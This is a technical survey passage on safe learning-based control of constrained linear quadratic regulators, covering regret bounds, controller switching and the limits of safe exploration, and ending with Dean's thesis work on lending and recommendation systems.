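The vehicle example shows how much known structure can help. Position changes by speed times the length of a step by definition, so the engineer can treat that equation as known and only the speed equation as uncertain. Without this structure, error bounds of 0.1 force the engineer to allow for a vehicle whose speed has no effect on its position.

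This example keeps the bounds of 0.1 for the speed equation and uses a controller that corrects each disturbance with three inputs. Without model error, disturbances can drive the speed and the input to 1.2. Model error acts like an extra disturbance to the speed of at most 0.4, which adds up to 0.8 to each. A vehicle that starts at rest at position zero therefore keeps its speed and input within 2 and its position within about 0.33, far inside the limits.

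### Linear controllers

When the state and input have limits, the best controller is piecewise affine, and computing it soon becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Dean et al. left open how much better this controller is than the best linear one.

In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson use a truncated linear controller for systems with one state variable. It applies u = −Kx where that is safe, and elsewhere applies the input that brings the expected next state exactly to the edge of the safe range.

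In the one-variable system with a = b = 1, uniform disturbances of up to 0.1, and limits of 0.125 on state and input, the expected next state must stay within 0.025 of zero to leave room for the disturbance. A truncated controller with K = 0.62 corrects the state gently near zero and more strongly only when it is more than about 0.065 away. With a cost of state squared plus input squared, its average cost is about 2% lower than the best linear controller's. Raising only the state's upper limit to 1 would not help the linear controller, because it responds the same way on both sides of zero, but the truncated controller could keep correcting gently on the upper side.

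Predictive controllers are nonlinear too, and Dean counts the one by Chen and colleagues, which also uses SLS, as a successful extension of her approach. It is harder to prove bounds on how much data a nonlinear controller requires, because the controller makes the whole closed loop nonlinear and much of the analysis behind the 2019 cost bound no longer applies.

### Exploring first and committing later

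The 2019 paper's comparison with the benchmark leaves out the costs of the experiment. Regret, which includes them, is the total extra cost over T steps compared with a benchmark controller that knows the system. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step goes to zero.

A simple way to achieve this is to explore for N steps and then commit to one controller. Each step of exploration costs a roughly constant amount more than the benchmark, so exploration adds about N. The estimation error is then proportional to 1/√N. If the extra cost per step is proportional to that error, the remaining steps add about T/√N. Ignoring constants, the regret is

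N + T/√N

The derivative of N + T/√N is 1 − T/(2N^(3/2)), which is zero at N = (T/2)^(2/3). Both terms are then of order T^(2/3). Over T = 1,000,000 steps, the sum is about 32,600 for N = 1,000, 20,000 for N = 10,000 and 103,000 for N = 100,000.

This calculation applies to the 2019 cost bound only if M, the extra cost of obeying tightened limits, shrinks at least as fast as the estimation error. If M shrank only like N^(−1/4), for instance, the calculation would give regret of order T^(4/5).

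Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht bound only the cost of the final controller and list online learning as future work. Schiffer and Janson mistakenly credit the 2019 paper with a T^(2/3) regret bound relative to the best safe controller of the form u = −Kx. The paper's benchmark is wider than that, since it includes linear controllers that use past states. The T^(2/3) bound comes from *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a 2018 paper that the four wrote with Horia Mania about a problem with no limits on state or input.

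### Changing controllers during a run

An algorithm that improves as it learns has to replace its controller repeatedly. Switching from one controller to another can violate the constraints even when each is safe on its own.

Suppose the next state is 0.5x + u + w, disturbances reach 0.1, and the state must stay within 0.125. Two controllers both compute the input from the last two disturbances. The first leaves a quarter of each disturbance in the state for one more step, and the second overshoots by a quarter:

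first controller: x(k) = w(k−1) + 0.25 w(k−2)

second controller: x(k) = w(k−1) − 0.25 w(k−2)

Either one keeps the state within 0.125. But if the engineer switches from the first to the second at step k, the next state is

x(k+1) = w(k) − 0.25 w(k−1) + 0.25 w(k−2)

If the engineer switches directly from the first controller to the second, the state can reach 0.15. This is because the second controller's input includes a correction for an overshoot that never happened, since the first controller was running. If the engineer makes the change in ten equal steps, the state stays within 0.13, so designing both controllers for a limit 0.005 stricter would leave enough room.

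In *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, Li, Das, Shamma and Li turn this idea into an algorithm for unknown systems. The algorithm tightens the limits slightly more than model error and noise require, which leaves room to change the controller slowly. New data change the estimates, and therefore the set of controllers that the algorithm can certify as safe. A straight path from the old controller to the new one may pass outside both the old and new sets, so the algorithm first moves to a controller that belongs to both, then to the new one.

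The algorithm works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. In an episode of length L, it adds noise of constant size for about L^(2/3) steps, updates the model, and then runs an improved controller without noise. The noise-free phase matters for the regret because, with noise of size η in every step, the extra cost per step would be roughly η plus an estimation error of 1/(η√T). This sum is smallest at η = T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4).

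The algorithm enforces the state and input constraints for every model within the error bound, but minimises the cost as if the estimated model were exact. Dean had found in experiments that minimising the estimated cost, subject to robust stability constraints, worked better than minimising the upper bound on the true cost. She did not know whether this held beyond the systems she had tested.

Li and colleagues prove regret of order T^(2/3) relative to both the best safe controller of the form u = −Kx and an established robust MPC scheme. They assume that the engineer knows a single linear controller that stabilises every system within the initial error bound. They also assume that some linear controller keeps the system a margin away from its limits, and that the initial model error is small compared with that margin. The system starts at or near zero, so the guarantee covers a drone holding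 its position in the wind but not its flight to that position.

The input limits always hold, but the state limits hold throughout the run with a probability that the engineer chooses, because later controllers rely on statistical error bounds. This probabilistic guarantee is weaker than the deterministic one for the 2019 experiment.

### Can regret grow as slowly as √T?

Dean asked in 2021 whether regret of order √T over T steps is possible for constrained LQR. Without constraints it is, and no algorithm can do better in general. The extra control cost per step then falls with the square of the estimation error, so exploring for N steps and then committing to a controller gives regret of about N + T/N, which is smallest at N = √T. With constraints, the controller must keep a safety margin proportional to the error itself, and the extra control cost from that margin may shrink no faster than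 the error. The same approach would then give regret of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

Schiffer and Janson (2025; Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, June 2026) prove regret of order √T for systems with one state variable and one input. Their algorithm first explores for about √T steps, which reduces the estimation error to about T^(−1/4).

If the disturbances are small compared with the limits, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller for the estimated system and corrects its input when necessary. It makes corrections in at most about a T^(−1/4) fraction of the steps, and each adds at most about T^(−1/4) to the control cost, so over T steps they add at most about √T.

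Large disturbances trigger corrections all the time, and these help the algorithm learn. A truncated controller follows a different rule near the limits, so its data contain two relations between state and input, which is enough to estimate a and b separately. The estimation error then falls like 1/√t without any added noise. If the extra cost at step t is proportional to 1/√t, the total over T steps grows like √T.

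In both cases the algorithm restricts each input to the range that is safe for every model within the current error bound, much like the safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger. The result improves on the rate of Li and colleagues and uses a stronger benchmark, the best truncated linear controller, but it holds only in one dimension. In several dimensions, an input may not be able to bring the state back to the safe range in one step. For example, the vehicle's input affects its position only after a delay. Schiffer and Janson also assume that the engineer knows the distribution of the disturbances and has an initial controller with some room to explore.

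In April 2026, Hutchinson and colleagues achieved √T regret for systems of any dimension with Gaussian disturbances by using chance constraints. In the long run, a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on variance. For example, if a position with mean zero must stay below 8 with 99% probability, its standard deviation can be at most 8/2.33, or about 3.4.

The algorithm therefore chooses a target covariance for state and input. It first picks an optimistic target, the one with the lowest control cost that any plausible system would allow. This target may be unsafe for the true system, so the algorithm mixes it with the covariance under zero input, giving the optimistic target as much weight as it can certify as safe. It also changes the target slowly because the actual covariance needs time to follow, a reason similar to that of Li and colleagues. The proof requires the system to be stable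 and to satisfy its chance constraints with some margin, either with zero input or under a known linear controller.

| Work | System | Limits | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any dimension, bounded disturbances | Hold throughout the run with high probability | Best safe u = −Kx | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson | One state variable, one input | Hold throughout the run with high probability | Best truncated linear controller | √T |
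| Hutchinson and colleagues | Any dimension, Gaussian disturbances | Each holds at each step with a stated probability | Best u = −Kx under the same chance constraints | √T |

T^(2/3) appears to be the best rate proved for multidimensional systems whose constraints must hold for every bounded disturbance. Hutchinson and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the one-dimensional approach extends to this case.

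### When safe experiments reveal too little

These algorithms all rely on safe inputs continuing to produce information. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, shows that such inputs can fail to do so, and that every algorithm's regret then grows in proportion to T.

In his simplest example, a device has a fixed amount of thermal headroom. Each command u, between 0 and 1, earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of the headroom. A healthy device has θ = 0 and a worn one has, say, θ = 1. The controller measures only θu plus Gaussian noise. Suppose the headroom is 1. If the device is known to be healthy, the controller can earn 10,000 in 10,000 steps. If the controller must also be safe for a worn device, it has to keep the sum of u² to at most 1 until it has evidence that the device is healthy. A constant command of 0.01 reaches that limit over the 10,000 steps and earns only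 100.

Using small commands for longer doesn't help, because they use less of the budget but also provide correspondingly less evidence. Saligrama measures the evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how well data distinguish two models. With noise of standard deviation 1, the controller can collect at most 0.5 units before it exceeds the budget for the worn device, however long it runs. To keep the probability of a violation at or below 1/T², it needs about 2 log T units, or about 18 for T = 10,000 steps.

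Saligrama proves the same kind of result for a constrained linear system with a quadratic cost, in which one unknown input direction uses up the safety margin. He also shows that learning succeeds when the safe experiments are repeatable, remain informative, and return the system to a common state from which it can continue.

The 2019 method assumes that its design problem has a solution even with the added noise included. A controller that solves it keeps bringing the state back towards zero, so the noise never pushes the state past its constraints and the engineer can keep adding it for as long as necessary. If no such controller exists, a longer experiment may not help.

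### Sensors and nonlinear systems

Dean and colleagues assume that the controller sees the exact state. In later work with Matni, Recht and Vickie Ye, Dean studied vehicles that use a learned function to estimate part of their state, their position, from camera images. Under suitable smoothness assumptions, the function's error is bounded near the training data, and a robust controller can keep the vehicle in that region. But this work assumes that the dynamics matrices A and B are known, so it does not cover the case where both the dynamics and the exact state are unknown.

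The assumption of linear dynamics is harder to remove. Suppose air resistance reduces the vehicle's speed by 0.01 × speed² in each step. An engineer could treat this as part of the disturbance, and the safety guarantee would still hold as long as the total disturbance stayed within the assumed bound. But at a speed of 8, the reduction is 0.64, more than six times the disturbance bound in the simulation. Air resistance also depends on the state and always acts against the motion, which violates the estimation theorem's assumption that disturbances are independent and have zero mean.

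Dean and colleagues write that the conflict between exploration and safety is "most compelling for nonlinear systems" and suggest an extension to linear systems that change over time. In her thesis, Dean also mentions Ho's (2020) extension of SLS to nonlinear dynamics. She is doubtful about cost guarantees, which are scarce for nonlinear systems even when the dynamics are known, and thinks aiming only for stability and safety may be more fruitful.

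### Comparison with safe reinforcement learning

Dean and colleagues limited their method to a narrow class of systems to get stronger statistical guarantees than most work on safe reinforcement learning, which covers general systems.

"Constraint" also has several meanings in this literature. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that much of it limits an average over the whole run, so a system may exceed a limit now if it makes up for it later. That may be acceptable for an energy budget, but not when the limit is a wall at the end of a track. Other work enforces limits at every step, but most of its regret bounds apply to systems with finitely many states or to training in separate episodes, so they don't cover a physical system that runs continuously.

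The method can complement reinforcement learning methods that start from a controller that is already safe. Dean and colleagues offer it as a way to design that controller from coarse estimates. The design still requires a linear model with correct error bounds, at least for the region where the system starts.

### Algorithms that act on people

In the second half of her thesis, Dean studies lending decisions and recommendation systems, which also change what they measure. A loan can alter a borrower's later credit score, and recommended videos can shape what a viewer wants to see next. She deliberately does not use optimal control for these problems.

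Dean argues that when a system consists of people, their interests and wellbeing are hard to measure, their behaviour is hard to predict, and there is no settled way to translate human values into a mathematical objective. A controller could then be optimal for a questionable goal under a wrong model. With a vehicle, an engineer can measure its position, predict its next state to within a known error, and write down a cost function that most people would accept.

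She instead analyses how simple decision rules affect people one step later. In a model of lending, she and her co-authors find that some fairness constraints can harm the groups they are meant to protect, for example when more loans lead to more defaults and lower credit scores. For recommendation systems, she measures which items users could reach by changing their own ratings or choices. This measure requires no assumption about what users should want.
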